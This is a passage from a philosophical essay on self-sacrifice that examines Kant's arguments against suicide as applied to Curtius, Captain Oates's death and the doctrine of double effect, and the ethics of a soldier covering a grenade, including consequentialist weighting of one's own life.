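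Stellino (2020), in *Immanuel Kant. The Moral Duty of Self-Preservation*, counts seven arguments against suicide in Kant's books and lectures. Two of them do not depend on duties to oneself. One is that human beings belong to God, who has posted them on earth like sentries, but this is hard to reconcile with Kant's view that a person cannot be anybody's property. The other is that someone who is ready to die at any moment no longer fears punishment and may commit any crime. This argument would count equally against a brave soldier. Three of the remaining arguments matter more for Curtius.

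The law-of-nature argument comes from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), and concerns a person whom misfortune has reduced to despair.

1. An act is wrong if one could not will its maxim, the principle one acts on, as a universal law of nature.
2. This person's maxim is to shorten life, out of self-love, when it threatens more evil than it promises satisfaction.
3. The natural function of self-love is to further life, so a nature in which the same feeling also destroyed life would contradict itself.
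4. Nobody could will such a law of nature, so acting on the maxim is wrong.

Curtius does not act on this maxim. He is not tired of life, and his principle is something like "I will give up my life when only that can save my country". Kant's contradiction depends on self-love both preserving life and ending it, and Stellino points out that no contradiction arises when the motive is unselfish. The argument is shaky even when applied to suicide from despair. Herbert Paton, a leading Kant scholar, called it the weakest of Kant's arguments, and Christine Korsgaard objects that a rational person need not be committed to the purposes nature gave their instincts.

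One could extend the argument to Curtius by dropping self-love and supposing a law of nature that everyone does whatever self-preservation requires. But Dowie (2022), in *Suicide and Homicide*, shows that the argument would then also forbid taking risks to save other people, which would make it wrong to become a firefighter or an army medical officer.

Kant's next argument in the *Groundwork* rests on another version of the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, which binds people regardless of what they want.

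1. Human beings exist as ends in themselves, so nobody may treat humanity merely as a means, whether in another person or in oneself.
2. People who destroy themselves to escape a difficult situation use themselves merely as a means of keeping their condition tolerable until life ends.
3. So they do wrong.

Here too the second premise is about escape. Stellino distinguishes a narrow reading of the argument, which rules out only deaths that people choose from desire or need, from a wide one, on which anybody who disposes of their own life uses their humanity merely as a means. Kant sometimes wrote as if he held the wide view. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he says that Jesus did not seek death in order to set a shining example, because that would have been suicide, and that nobody may dispose of their own life as a means, "whatever the end". In the *Metaphysics of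 Morals* he classes giving away or selling a tooth to be implanted in someone else's jaw as partial self-murder, although a person who gives away a tooth is not escaping from anything. Radbaz was more lenient and admired a man for giving up a hand to save a life.

The wide view does not follow easily from Kant's own account of what it is to use someone merely as a means. In his example of a false promise, the person I deceive "cannot possibly agree" to what I am doing and cannot share my purpose. But Curtius does agree, and the purpose is his own. Critics whom Stellino discusses say much the same about people who end their lives for their own sake. Héctor Wittwer argues that we treat somebody as a thing when we ignore their will, whereas people who end their own lives are carrying out theirs. One defence, from Richard Dean, is that the wrong consists in giving up rational nature, which has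 unconditional value, for something that one merely happens to want. That may be a fair answer about someone who wants to be rid of their troubles, but it is much less convincing about Curtius, who gives up one rational being for the sake of many others.

The remaining argument, from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, does not mention motives at all.

1. People are subject to duties for as long as they live.
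2. Someone who ends their own life withdraws from every duty at once.
3. Nobody who is subject to duties can have the authority to withdraw from all of them.
4. So nobody may end their own life.

Kant adds that morality exists in the world only in persons, so anyone who destroys the moral agent in themselves removes morality from the world as far as they can. If this argument works, it applies to Curtius as much as to the person in despair. David James objected that morality survives the death of any one person. But Kant's phrase "as far as he can" answers this, since Kant need only mean the morality in that person.

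More seriously, the argument seems to apply to soldiers too. Paul Edwards, in the Society of Apothecaries' *Kant On Suicide*, observes that a soldier who dies nobly in battle removes as much morality from the world as a suicide does, while a coward who runs away preserves himself for further moral action. Edwards thinks Kant confused the duty to do one's duty while alive with a duty to stay alive as long as possible. If my neighbour has a heart attack in my house, I must call a doctor, but I had no duty to live next door to him.

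Curtius also leaves thousands of moral agents alive who might otherwise have died. If the aim were to have as much morality in the world as possible, this would favor his act. Kant would presumably reply that Curtius is under a constraint, like the surgeon, and may not destroy the moral agent in himself even to preserve others. This position is consistent, but it cannot explain why Kant admires the soldier, because that explanation requires a difference in how the two men die.

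### Victims of fate

Kant distinguished suicide from other deaths in lectures on ethics that he probably gave around 1775, before his main ethical works, and that survive only in students' notes. "What constitutes suicide is the intention to destroy oneself," he says in the University of Utah selection. A man who shortens his life by intemperance is imprudent, but he did not mean to die. Kant calls soldiers who fall in battle "victims of fate". He holds that a sovereign may order his subjects to fight to the death but not to commit suicide, and that a soldier who runs away and abandons his comrades is a coward.

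Kant told his students, "It is better to sacrifice one's life than one's morality," and he thought that people who can survive only by disgraceful conduct are obliged to die instead. His self-regarding constraint therefore forbids a particular way of dying rather than every avoidable death.

Kant used two famous Roman deaths to show where the line falls between suicide and other ways of losing one's life. One was the death of Lucretia, a noblewoman who killed herself after the king's son raped her. Kant said she should have defended her honour to the death, which would not have been suicide. This is a harsh judgement of a victim. It also shows that the line depends little on what the world loses, since Lucretia would have died either way.

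Cato is a closer match for Curtius, because he killed himself partly for his country. He was a Roman statesman who led the resistance to Julius Caesar and saw that he could not escape capture. If he gave in, other Romans would too, but his suicide might spur them to fight on. Kant admits that appearances favour Cato and calls his the only case of its kind. Scholars who think that Kant allowed exceptions often cite this passage. Stellino replies that they overlook a later part of the same lecture, where Kant says it would have been noble for Cato to stand firm under any torture Caesar might have inflicted, but not to take his own life. Kant therefore did not think that the hope of rallying the Romans excused Cato.

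Curtius looks worse than Cato by this standard, as nobody was hunting him. He chose certain death, and his plan required it. In the passage about Jesus, Kant says that one may risk one's life, or endure death at another's hand when avoiding it would mean betraying a duty, but that one may not be the "author" of one's own death. Wittwer takes "author" to mean someone who kills himself by his own action. Stellino suspects that Kant meant anyone who deliberately brings about their own death, even at the hands of others, because Kant can't have thought that a man weary of life who throws himself to the lions is a victim of fate. Curtius seems to be the author of his death on either reading.

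Schuessler, in *Kant, casuistry and casuistical questions*, asks whether Kant would also have condemned a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He thinks Kant might not have, because somebody else threw the grenade and so the soldier did not set off what kills him. Schuessler admits that the line between the two cases is very thin, and it is hard to see any line at all, since Curtius did not open the chasm either. If there is a difference, it is that the soldier wants his body to stop the blast and would be glad to survive, whereas Curtius offers the gods his life.

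### A shipwreck and an inoculation

Although Kant admires soldiers, he has reservations about rescuers, most of whom only risk their lives. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he considers a man who loses his life trying to save people from a shipwreck. He says that some people count the attempt as a duty and most count it as meritorious, but that our esteem is "much weakened" because the man seems to have infringed his duty to himself. Kant finds giving one's life to save one's country a clearer case of magnanimity, but he still feels "some scruple" about whether it is a perfect duty, meaning a strict one that allows no exceptions, to do this "spontaneously and unbidden". Curtius acted unbidden, unlike a soldier under orders.

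This is milder than the language of the lectures, because Kant does not say the rescuer did wrong. He is writing here about moral education. He objects to teachers who hold up noble and meritorious deeds to children, because he thinks this turns them into dreamers who neglect their ordinary duties. He would rather have them admire a witness who refuses to lie even when a tyrant threatens him with a terrible death. Kant distrusted the special admiration others reserve for supererogatory acts, because he thought the flattering idea of one's own merit mixes self-love into the motive.

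Kant's question about smallpox concerns risking one's life in order to preserve it, not sacrificing it. In the eighteenth century, inoculation meant deliberately infecting a person with a mild case of the live disease, which protected most people but killed some. Kant observes that a sailor does not cause the storm he faces, while the inoculated person brings on the dangerous illness himself. He asks whether inoculation is therefore allowed.

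Ramsauer reports that Kant opposed smallpox inoculation in his handwritten notes. Kant wrote that people who risk their lives willingly or out of indifference are open to the charge of suicide, and that the prospect of an advantage, however certain, cannot justify means contrary to the moral law. Yet if inoculation kills one person in a hundred and smallpox will kill one in ten of those who refuse it, anyone who goes by expected outcomes will choose inoculation, and so, presumably, will anyone who has a duty to preserve their own life.

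If Kant meant this as a rule about every risk, it would forbid the shipwreck rescue and most of what soldiers do. The lectures suggest a narrower rule. In the University of Utah selection he says that we should not risk our lives for "interested and private purposes", though we may have to lose them for the sake of duty. That makes his position more coherent but rather strange. Most people think that you may risk your life for your own benefit, and they argue only about how much you must risk for others. Kant lets you face cannon fire for your country but objects to inoculation, a much smaller danger that you accept in order to live longer. He seems to have thought that the inoculated person puts prudence above duty, but here prudence and the duty to stay alive are both reasons to be inoculated.

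### What Kant thought of Curtius

According to notes that Vigilantius took at Kant's lectures in 1793 and 1794, Kant said that it can never be allowable "to kill myself in fulfilment of a duty to others", and that Curtius is "acting contrary to duty" when he leaps into the chasm to preserve the Roman people.

Before these notes received much attention in the debate, readers could easily take the printed question as an invitation to make exceptions. The philosophers David James and Margaret Battin both concluded that Kant seems to regard Curtius's death as morally justified. In 2003 Yvonne Unna searched Kant's other writings and the lecture notes and found that he had answered, or at least suggested an answer to, four of the five listed questions. She concluded that he always rejected suicide as immoral. Stellino agrees and criticises later scholars for ignoring her work.

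The strict reading is probably right about Kant, although the evidence is imperfect. Vigilantius, not Kant, wrote the notes, and a few years later Kant published the question without the answer, so he may have come to doubt it. But his other recorded answers are just as strict, and this one fits the structure of his ethics. Ramsauer notes that Kant regarded self-preservation as a perfect duty and helping others as an imperfect one, which leaves people some choice about when and how to help. If the two seem to clash, the perfect duty takes precedence. The number of people Curtius might save makes no difference, and Kant mentions no threshold at which it would.

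Kant's answer about another man on the list is less satisfying. A mad dog has bitten him, and when he feels the madness coming on, he kills himself so that he will not harm anyone. Dennis Cooley, who defends a Kantian duty to die in some circumstances, thinks that Kant would have approved. But in Vigilantius's notes Kant replies that the man could have had himself tied up, and that doctors had recently found a remedy involving oil. The oil was no cure. Tying him up is a reasonable suggestion, but it shows only that this man had an alternative, not what someone without one should do. Curtius, if we believe the seers, had no alternative.

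Kant's text leaves one possible way to excuse Curtius. Kant says that we can call a deliberate killing of oneself "self-murder" only when we can show that it is a crime. Elke Schmidt and Dieter Schönecker, whom Stellino quotes, conclude that the casuistical questions are about which deaths count as self-murder, not whether self-murder is sometimes permissible. On this reading, one could hold that self-murder is always wrong and still excuse Curtius by denying that he committed it. This defense is hard to reconcile with Vigilantius's notes, where Kant condemns what Curtius did without relying on the word "self-murder".

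Kant already knew the answers to the questions he printed, and Schuessler thinks they were classroom exercises. Kant grew up among Pietists, a Protestant movement that used such questions even with young children, and he recommends them for moral instruction. In one of his sample dialogues, a teacher asks about a subtle lie that would bring a great benefit and hurt nobody, and the pupil answers that he ought not to lie, however great the benefit. If the question about Curtius works in the same way, the right answer is a firm no, and pupils who start weighing Rome against one man have not understood what a perfect duty is.

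Ramsauer finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that generations of Kant scholars have failed a test for schoolchildren. He thinks the questions illustrate different kinds of moral difficulty. The person who wants to be inoculated is tempted to put advantage before morality. Frederick the Great carried the means to kill himself in war, presumably so that no captor could force him to accept terms that would harm Prussia. Ramsauer takes his problem to be human frailty, because Frederick expects to give way under pressure and plans for it. Only Curtius and the man with rabies face a real conflict between the reason to preserve their own lives and the reason to protect other people. Ramsauer agrees with Schuessler that Kant decided against both men, so they disagree about why Kant asked the questions.

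Frederick's case is the only one for which nobody has found an answer. Schuessler suggests that publicly judging a Prussian king would have been risky, and he has little doubt about what Kant thought in private. The king is in the same position as the captured spy, so Kant's treatment of the case doesn't help a Kantian who wants to excuse the spy.

### Kantians who disagree with Kant

Stellino insists on distinguishing what Kant said from what one can say in the spirit of his ethics. Thomas Hill, an American philosopher, accepts that Kant was rigidly opposed to suicide but finds the position untenable. He thinks the idea of humanity as an end in itself leads to a more moderate view, on which some suicides are "justified and even commendable". This view keeps the duty to oneself but makes it depend on whether the person's reasons show respect for their own humanity, and a reason like Curtius's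 is more likely to do so than most.

David Velleman starts from the value of persons and reaches a different exception. He argues that a Kantian could accept a person's death where unbearable pain has already broken down the person and undermined their dignity. Michael Cholbi objects that dignity in Kant's sense cannot be lost through pain or mental decline, so the exception is not really Kantian. Even if Velleman is right, his exception does not cover Curtius, who is young, healthy and fully rational when he leaps. If a person's value is the reason not to destroy them, Curtius seems to have more reason to stay alive than anyone the exception covers.

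Dowie appeals to the symmetry between oneself and others to argue for exceptions to Kant's prohibition on suicide. Kant thought that killing other people is sometimes permissible, for example in war. Dowie reasons that if one may kill somebody else to protect people, one should be allowed to kill oneself for the same purpose, since one's own life has the same value. One of his examples is a secret agent who dies to protect state secrets whose discovery would endanger others. But the people whom soldiers may kill are enemy fighters, and Curtius threatens nobody. The proper comparison is with killing an innocent person to save a city, which Kant would certainly forbid. Strict symmetry therefore supports Kant's verdict on Curtius. To permit the leap, one has to say that Curtius's consent makes a difference, and that means accepting a self-other asymmetry that Kant rejects.

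Whether respect for persons forbids self-sacrifice therefore depends on what respect consists in. If it consists mainly in not using people for purposes they do not share, which is how Kant explains the wrong of a false promise, then Curtius, the soldier and the shipwreck rescuer all act permissibly, at least if they know what they are doing and nobody has pushed them into it. Respect would still rule out some sacrifices. Someone who gives up their life because they believe other people count for more makes the same mistake as the student in Auschwitz, and a Kantian can say so without forbidding heroism.

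Or one may think that humanity in a person is inviolable, so that even that person may not dispose of it. This view forbids Curtius's leap but need not forbid all heroism, because soldiers and rescuers can lose their lives without disposing of them, and Kant's category of the victim of fate is meant to cover such people. But the heroes he admires and the heroes he condemns may be equally brave, equally certain to die and equally concerned for others. Suppose that a messenger saves Rome by crossing a battlefield to deliver a warning, knowing that he will not come back. Kant can praise him and blame Curtius only if it matters morally that Curtius had to die to save Rome, while the messenger only had to arrive. The value of a rational being cannot explain why this matters, since a rational being dies in both cases.

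## Captain Oates: intending one's death or only foreseeing it

Kant admired soldiers who die as victims of fate and condemned Curtius for causing his own death. Captain Lawrence Oates, a British cavalry officer who went to the South Pole with Robert Falcon Scott, is hard to place in either group. On the return journey in March 1912, when he was too ill to keep up, he walked out of the tent into a blizzard, apparently so that the others would no longer have to wait for him. The others still died about two weeks later.

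### What Scott's diary records

Almost everything people know about Oates's death comes from Scott's diary, in Project Gutenberg's *Scott's Last Expedition, Volume I*. Edgar Evans, one of the five men who reached the Pole, died in February. The other four dragged their sledge from one depot of food and fuel to the next, in temperatures that sometimes fell below minus 40 degrees. On 2 March Oates showed the others his frostbitten toes, and by 6 March he could no longer pull. Each morning the others had to wait for him because of his feet, and they partly lost the warmth of their breakfast.

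On 10 March Oates asked Edward Wilson, the party's doctor, whether he had a chance. Wilson said he didn't know, though Scott thought Oates had none. Even without Oates, Scott wrote, the rest might have "a dog's chance, but no more". On 12 March they had food for seven days, could manage about six miles a day and expected to be 47 miles from the main depot by evening, which would leave them five miles short.

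A few days later Oates said he couldn't go on and proposed that they leave him in his sleeping bag. They refused, and he struggled on for a few more miles. He went to sleep that night "hoping not to wake". In the morning he said, "I am just going outside and may be some time," and left. Scott writes that they knew he was walking to his death and tried to dissuade him. The other three got within 11 miles of the depot before a blizzard trapped them in their tent, where they died.

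Scott doesn't say that Oates gave a reason for leaving. The usual explanation, that he did it for his friends, fits his earlier proposal and is probably right. But he had been in severe pain for weeks and may also have wanted it to end.

### Did the blizzard kill him?

The British philosopher R. F. Holland denied that Oates committed suicide, because "the blizzard killed him". If Oates had shot himself, Holland would have called it suicide. Bruce Suttle reports this argument and several replies in *Suicide: The Ultimate Inside-Out ad Hominem Argument*.

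Holland's test seems to be what killed the person, and that can't be right. Frey (1981), in *Suicide and Self-inflicted Death*, argues that a death need not be self-inflicted to be a suicide. Someone might arrange to be killed by another person, for example. Windt, in *What Counts as Suicide?*, imagines a depressed hiker who slips off a log into a river and then decides not to swim. The river kills the hiker, just as the blizzard killed Oates, but Windt counts the hiker's death as a suicide.

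Tom Beauchamp, an American philosopher, considers Oates a clear case of suicide for the sake of others. Beauchamp defines suicide as bringing about one's own death intentionally and without coercion, but he makes an exception for deaths from conditions that the person did not arrange for the purpose of dying. Oates did not arrange the blizzard, so the exception might seem to cover him. Beauchamp could answer that Oates arranged to die of cold by giving up his shelter. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether dying was Oates's purpose.

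Joseph Margolis thinks people normally refuse to call it suicide when a rational person gives up their life for some further purpose. Suttle's stricter definition counts a death as suicide only if no change in its expected results would have changed the person's mind. He says Oates would have stayed in the tent if he had known that going would not help. Perhaps he would have, but Oates had gone to sleep hoping not to wake, so he might have gone out anyway. Suttle accepts that his definition also excludes people who end their lives to escape pain, but most people would take this as a sign that the definition is wrong.

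At the other extreme, *Choosing death* (1996), a lecture to psychiatrists, describes a wide definition of suicide that requires only knowing that one's act will lead to one's death. Under this definition, Oates's death is a suicide, but so is that of the passer-by who closes the gate in the tunnel.

Windt's own view is more believable. He thinks the concept of suicide has several criteria, such as causing one's death, knowing that one will die, wanting to die and choosing to die. No fixed set of them, in his view, is present in every suicide and absent from every other death. Oates knew he would die, and at least for one night he wanted to. He also seems to have cared mainly about his friends. Windt expects some cases to be borderline, and this looks like one of them. As Suttle points out, a morally neutral definition would not tell us whether Oates did wrong. For that we need to know what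 a rule against killing oneself forbids.

### Aquinas and the four conditions

Philosophers usually approach this question with the doctrine of double effect, which most trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas observes that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. People who defend themselves may intend to save their own lives and not to kill the attacker, provided they use no more force than they need. He does not apply this to giving up one's own life, and he adds in the same article that people must take more care of their own lives than of other people's.

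Aquinas's treatment of Samson suggests that he would not have applied the distinction between intending one's death and only foreseeing it. In the Bible, Samson pulls down a building on his enemies and himself. Aquinas follows Augustine in excusing him only because the Holy Ghost had secretly commanded it. If Aquinas had thought of Samson's death as a side effect, he would not have needed the secret command to excuse him.

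The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria took this step in his *Lecture on Homicide* of 1530. He says that Samson wanted to kill his enemies and might well have wished to save himself, so we can excuse him without appealing to a revelation. He also discusses two starving people with enough bread for one, a case close to the rabbis' jug of water. Vitoria thinks the owner may give the bread away and that doing so is probably praiseworthy, although he admits that many theologians disagree. He says the same about a shipwrecked servant who gives up the only plank to a king or to any neighbour.

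Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, which allows an act with a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
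4. there is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that a person who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Oates had tried to do this by asking the others to leave him behind, and when they refused he marched on.

### Oates, the grenade and the lifeboat

Oates, a soldier who covers a grenade with his body, and a passenger who gives up a seat in a lifeboat all seem to meet the requirement that the act be good or indifferent in itself, since there is nothing wrong with leaving a tent, lying down or standing up. But these descriptions leave out whatever makes the acts deadly, just as "bending a finger" does when it describes firing a gun. Peter Cataldo, a recent defender of the doctrine, instead requires that the act's "moral object", roughly what the person is choosing to do, not be immoral. The passenger is choosing to give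 someone a seat, which is plainly good. Oates may have been choosing to free his friends of a burden, or he may have been choosing to die, and we can't tell which without knowing what he intended.

The passenger and the soldier clearly don't intend to die, since the passenger would be delighted if another ship appeared and the soldier if the grenade failed to go off. Oates's case is less clear because he had hoped to die in his sleep. Hoping for something is different from intending it. A nurse who did nothing to cause a suffering patient's death may still be relieved by it, and Oates may likewise have welcomed death while going out only to help the others. But the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* says that one may not "positively will" the bad effect, and lying down in the hope of not waking comes close to that.

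The requirement that the bad effect not be the means is the hardest to apply. The lifeboat case is easy, because the empty seat saves the other person even if the one who gave it up swims ashore. With the grenade, the soldier's body has to absorb the blast, and it is hard to separate that from his death. Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm to him as a means of saving the rest. Kagan thinks the same is true when the soldier jumps. One could reply that shoving him is wrong because he did not agree to it, whatever anyone intended. I think this explanation is better, but it relies on consent and does not need double effect.

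Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher, defended the volunteer differently. In *Toward a Consistent Natural-Law Ethics of Killing* (1970), he argues that when a person performs a single indivisible act, none of its effects is a means to another, even if the harm comes first. A mother who puts herself between her child and an attacking animal saves the child and suffers the injury in the same act. The soldier's act is also indivisible. But starving explorers who kill a companion to eat him perform two acts, killing and eating, and the first is a bad means to the second.

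Oates's presence slowed his friends, so his absence would be enough to help them. If another expedition had picked him up a hundred yards from the tent, his plan would have worked just as well. His earlier proposal to be left behind in his sleeping bag supports this reading, because it would have helped the others while he was still alive.

But the others had turned that proposal down. Scott was proud that they had stuck by their sick companions, and they had stayed with Evans until two hours after his death. They would not leave Oates while he was alive and within reach, so he could help them only by going where they could not bring him back, and in that weather he could not do that and live. One can still say that he intended only to be absent, but by then there was very little difference between being absent and being dead.

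If we allow such fine distinctions, it is hard to know where to stop. The captured spy, for example, needs only silence, not death. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if people intend only what is strictly necessary for their purpose. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Joshua Knobe's psychological research adds to the difficulty by showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Those who say that Oates merely foresaw his death may do so partly because they admire him.

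It is easier to judge whether he had a serious enough reason. By Scott's figures on 12 March, less than one extra mile a day would have got the party to the depot before the food ran out. If Oates's leaving raised each of his three companions' chance of survival from nothing to one in twenty, the expected gain was 0.15 of a life, and Oates lost a few days of his own. The soldier has a good reason to cover the grenade if several comrades are close by, but not if they have time to run. Whether he must cover it is a separate question. The passenger gives one life for one life. Vitoria thought that was enough, but Aquinas's remark about taking more care of one's own life suggests that it is not.

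### A father on a life raft

Even someone who plainly does not intend to die may do wrong by accepting death. In a later discussion in Catholic Bridge's *Life, Health, and Bodily Inviolability*, Grisez imagines Sam, who has a wife and several small children. Sam wins a place on a life raft in a fair lottery, gives it to a single woman and goes down with the ship. Grisez says this could have been a heroic act of mercy if Sam had no dependants. But Grisez says that Sam unfairly forsakes his family, and calls the act "wrongful killing of himself", though he grants that strong emotion and confusion could lessen Sam's guilt.

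On Grisez's theory, giving up one's life is sometimes wrong, sometimes required and otherwise optional. A fire fighter who jumps to safety and leaves a child in the flames does wrong, because she had a duty to save the child. Passengers on the *Titanic* who had no such duty, and whose other responsibilities left them free to choose, could rightly give up their places or keep them.

Grisez's example of a praiseworthy sacrifice is Maximilian Kolbe, a priest who offered to die in place of a fellow prisoner with a wife and family. Rabbi Meisels refused a student permission to make the same kind of exchange. Grisez says that Kolbe accepted his death as a side effect of saving the other man, but this is harder to maintain than in the lifeboat case, because the guards spared the man only on condition that someone else die instead. Grisez has to say that Kolbe chose to take the man's place, and that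 the killing was the guards' doing.

The Catholic Church has since created a separate route to sainthood for such people. Until 2017 the usual routes were martyrdom and heroic virtue. *Maiorem hac dilectionem* (Francis, 2017) added the "offer of life". Its title comes from the verse about laying down one's life for one's friends, which Vitoria had also quoted. The candidate must have freely offered their life and accepted "a certain and untimely death" out of charity, and the death must be linked to the offer. The candidate must also have practised the Christian virtues to at least an ordinary degree and have a reputation for holiness. Beatification, the step before sainthood, requires a miracle after the death.

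The letter does not mention double effect, but its language of accepting death fits the doctrine, and it does not lift the ban on killing oneself. The criteria do not require that the offer save anyone, so under them the deaths of Oates's companions would not count against him.

### Judging the man and judging what he did

Consequentialists think that Oates's intention doesn't affect whether his act was right. Imagine two men in his position, one who goes out wanting to die and another who wants only to free his friends. Both walk the same distance into the same storm, and their friends gain the same chance of surviving. A consequentialist says that the two acts are equally right, and that we learn something about the men from their different aims. We may admire the second man more, or pity the first more. If Oates had asked for advice again on the last morning, it would have been odd to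 tell him that he could go as long as he had the right aim.

Defenders of double effect can answer that aims affect what people do next. If a rescue party had appeared, a man who had walked out to free his friends would have gone with it, while a man who had walked out to die might have hidden. But consequentialists can account for this difference by judging the hiding as a separate act, and in March 1912 no rescue party was coming. The consequentialists therefore have the stronger argument about Oates himself. Intention may still affect whether other acts are right, since the doctrine also applies to harming people who have not volunteered.

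Consequentialists disagree about what the companions' deaths show. If we judge by expected outcomes, Oates did the right thing, since he gave up a few days of life for a small chance of saving three people. The chance may have been smaller than he thought. Scott wrote a day or so later that he didn't think any of them believed in his heart that they would get through. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater argues in his essay *Altruistic Suicide* that the critical delay had come in February, when Evans was failing. But even a very small chance was worth those few days.

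Judging by actual outcomes means comparing what happened with what would have happened if Oates had stayed. He would probably have died within days, and his three companions would have died too. Going out therefore saved nobody and shortened his life a little. Whether it was wrong then depends on whether that extra time was worth having for a man in his condition, which has nothing to do with his friends. If the blizzard had lifted for two days and the three had reached the depot, the same act would have been a great success. Most people think it was equally admirable either way, which is easier to explain if we judge by what he could expect.

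AskPhilosophers, discussing the soldier and the grenade, objects that people often can't tell beforehand which act will turn out better. The objection is weak here, because Oates had so little to lose by being wrong. He would have had more to lose, and his friends more to gain, if he had gone earlier. On 6 March, Scott still thought a fit party would have hopes of getting through. An act consequentialist should therefore say that Oates ought to have gone about then, and that when he finally asked his friends to leave him in his sleeping bag, they ought to have agreed. Scott wrote only, "That we could not do." Grisez might allow them to agree, since he thinks starving explorers may divide their food among the stronger members and let the weaker die.

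## A soldier and a grenade: sacrifice that is allowed but not required

Oates gave up a few days of life, but the best-known modern example of self-sacrifice concerns a healthy man with decades ahead of him. In his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes", the British philosopher J. O. Urmson described soldiers practising with live hand grenades. One grenade slips and rolls into the group, and a soldier throws himself on it and shields the others with his body. Urmson thought that if the soldier had taken cover instead, nobody could have told him afterwards that he ought to have thrown himself on the grenade, and that no officer could decently have ordered him to. But what he did was clearly better than taking cover.

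Philosophers at the time mostly sorted acts into duties, wrongs and acts of no moral interest, and the soldier's act is none of these. Urmson called people like him heroes, meaning that they go beyond duty by mastering their fear, or without needing to master it. A saint in his sense does the same with self-interest, as a doctor might who volunteers to work in a city with plague. *Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'*, a 1963 reply, defended the threefold division, and a later reply, also titled *Saints and Heroes*, denied that any act goes beyond duty. Heroes often seem to agree with these critics, because they say they only did what they had to do. Urmson answered that the doctor may modestly say this about himself, but it would be absurd for anyone else to say it about him.

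Major Roi Klein, deputy commander of an Israeli infantry battalion, died much as Urmson's soldier did, on 26 July 2006 in the Lebanese town of Bint Jbeil. Soldiers who were there, quoted in Katz's *Officer who sacrificed life in Lebanon may get Medal of Valor*, said he threw his body over a grenade that had landed among his men. He was 31 and had a wife and two children, according to the Jewish news agency JTA. He lived for a few minutes after the blast and, according to Sefaria's *Risking one life for another*, told the soldiers who came to treat him to look after another wounded officer. The army nominated him for its highest decoration, but Haredim 10's *20 years later* (2026) reports that he received the Medal of Courage instead.

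Klein had responsibilities that Urmson's soldier lacked. He was in command under fire, and an officer's duty to his men may require more of him than ordinary morality does. He was also a father, like Grisez's passenger who wrongly gives up his place on the raft, though people who admire Klein evidently don't think he wronged his children. Common opinion is clearer about Urmson's soldier. Ryding (1985) writes in *Moraliskt överkvalificerade handlingar* that, at least in our own culture, we admire the soldier but would not have reproached him for saving himself.

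### Too many lives or too few

Act consequentialists think jumping on the grenade is sometimes required and sometimes wrong, whereas common opinion treats it as allowed but not required. Suppose the soldier has forty years left and will survive if he takes cover, while jumping is certain to kill him and save everyone else. If jumping would save one comrade who also has forty years left, the two acts are equally good and he may do either. If it would save two such comrades, he must jump. If it would save one older comrade with thirty years left, jumping is wrong because it loses ten years overall. It is also wrong if the grenade would only have cost a comrade his foot.

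The same happens when the deaths are uncertain. If two comrades are in range and each has a 60 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths if the soldier takes cover is 1.2, so he must jump. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the expected number is 0.8 and he must not jump. He may choose only if the chance is exactly 50 per cent. Most people would call him a hero for jumping in any of these cases, and few would expect him to do the calculation.

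In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill honoured people who can give up their own happiness for others, but he denied that the sacrifice is good in itself. He considered it "wasted" if it doesn't increase total happiness, and thought that someone who gives up happiness for any other purpose deserves no more admiration than an ascetic on a pillar. In his book on Auguste Comte, he distinguished a standard of altruism that everyone must meet from a higher degree that is meritorious but not obligatory.

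Urmson thought that utilitarians could defend such a line, much as rule consequentialists do, because ordinary people could not live up to a code that demanded heroism and would lose respect for it. This is a good reason not to blame a soldier who takes cover, but it leaves open whether he does wrong, and Urmson's example seemed to show that he doesn't.

### Counting your own life ten times

Scheffler's multiplier of ten lets the soldier give his own good ten times its normal weight. He may therefore take cover if no more than ten equal lives are at stake, but he must jump if there are eleven. He may also give his own good only its normal weight, so he never does wrong by choosing the best outcome.

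The rule also covers risks. If a rescue is sure to work and has a probability p of killing the rescuer, it is optional as long as 10p is at least the number of lives it would save. So one must rescue a single stranger whenever the risk is below one in ten. The rabbis' views about danger correspond to different multipliers in place of 10. Karo thought that the victim's certain death outweighs the rescuer's possible one, which gives the rescuer's life no extra weight, a multiplier of one. Radbaz, on Westreich's reading, required a rescue whenever the rescuer would probably survive, which amounts to a multiplier of two.

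The number ten seems arbitrary. Helen Frowe, a British philosopher, has raised the worry that no single number gives acceptable results in every case. Ten may be too low for a life, but it is probably too high for a headache, because it lets someone refuse a headache that would spare nine other people one just like it. One answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to let the number grow with the size of the sacrifice. A person might count their own headache five times and their legs or life twenty or thirty times, and perhaps nobody ever has to accept being tortured to death, however many people it would save.

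A more serious problem is that Scheffler accepted options without constraints. If the soldier may give his own life ten times the weight of anyone else's, and killing is no worse than letting die, he may also drag a comrade onto the grenade to save himself. Kagan made this objection in the 1980s. Adding a rule against killing avoids this result, but we then have to explain why the prospect of losing his life excuses the soldier from saving people but does not excuse him for killing one.

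### Treating yourself worse than others

The multiplier also doesn't make it permissible for the soldier to die for the older comrade, even if he wants to. He may count his own life at its normal weight or at ten times that weight, but either way he loses more than the comrade gains. The sacrifice is permissible only if he may also count his own life for less than its normal weight.

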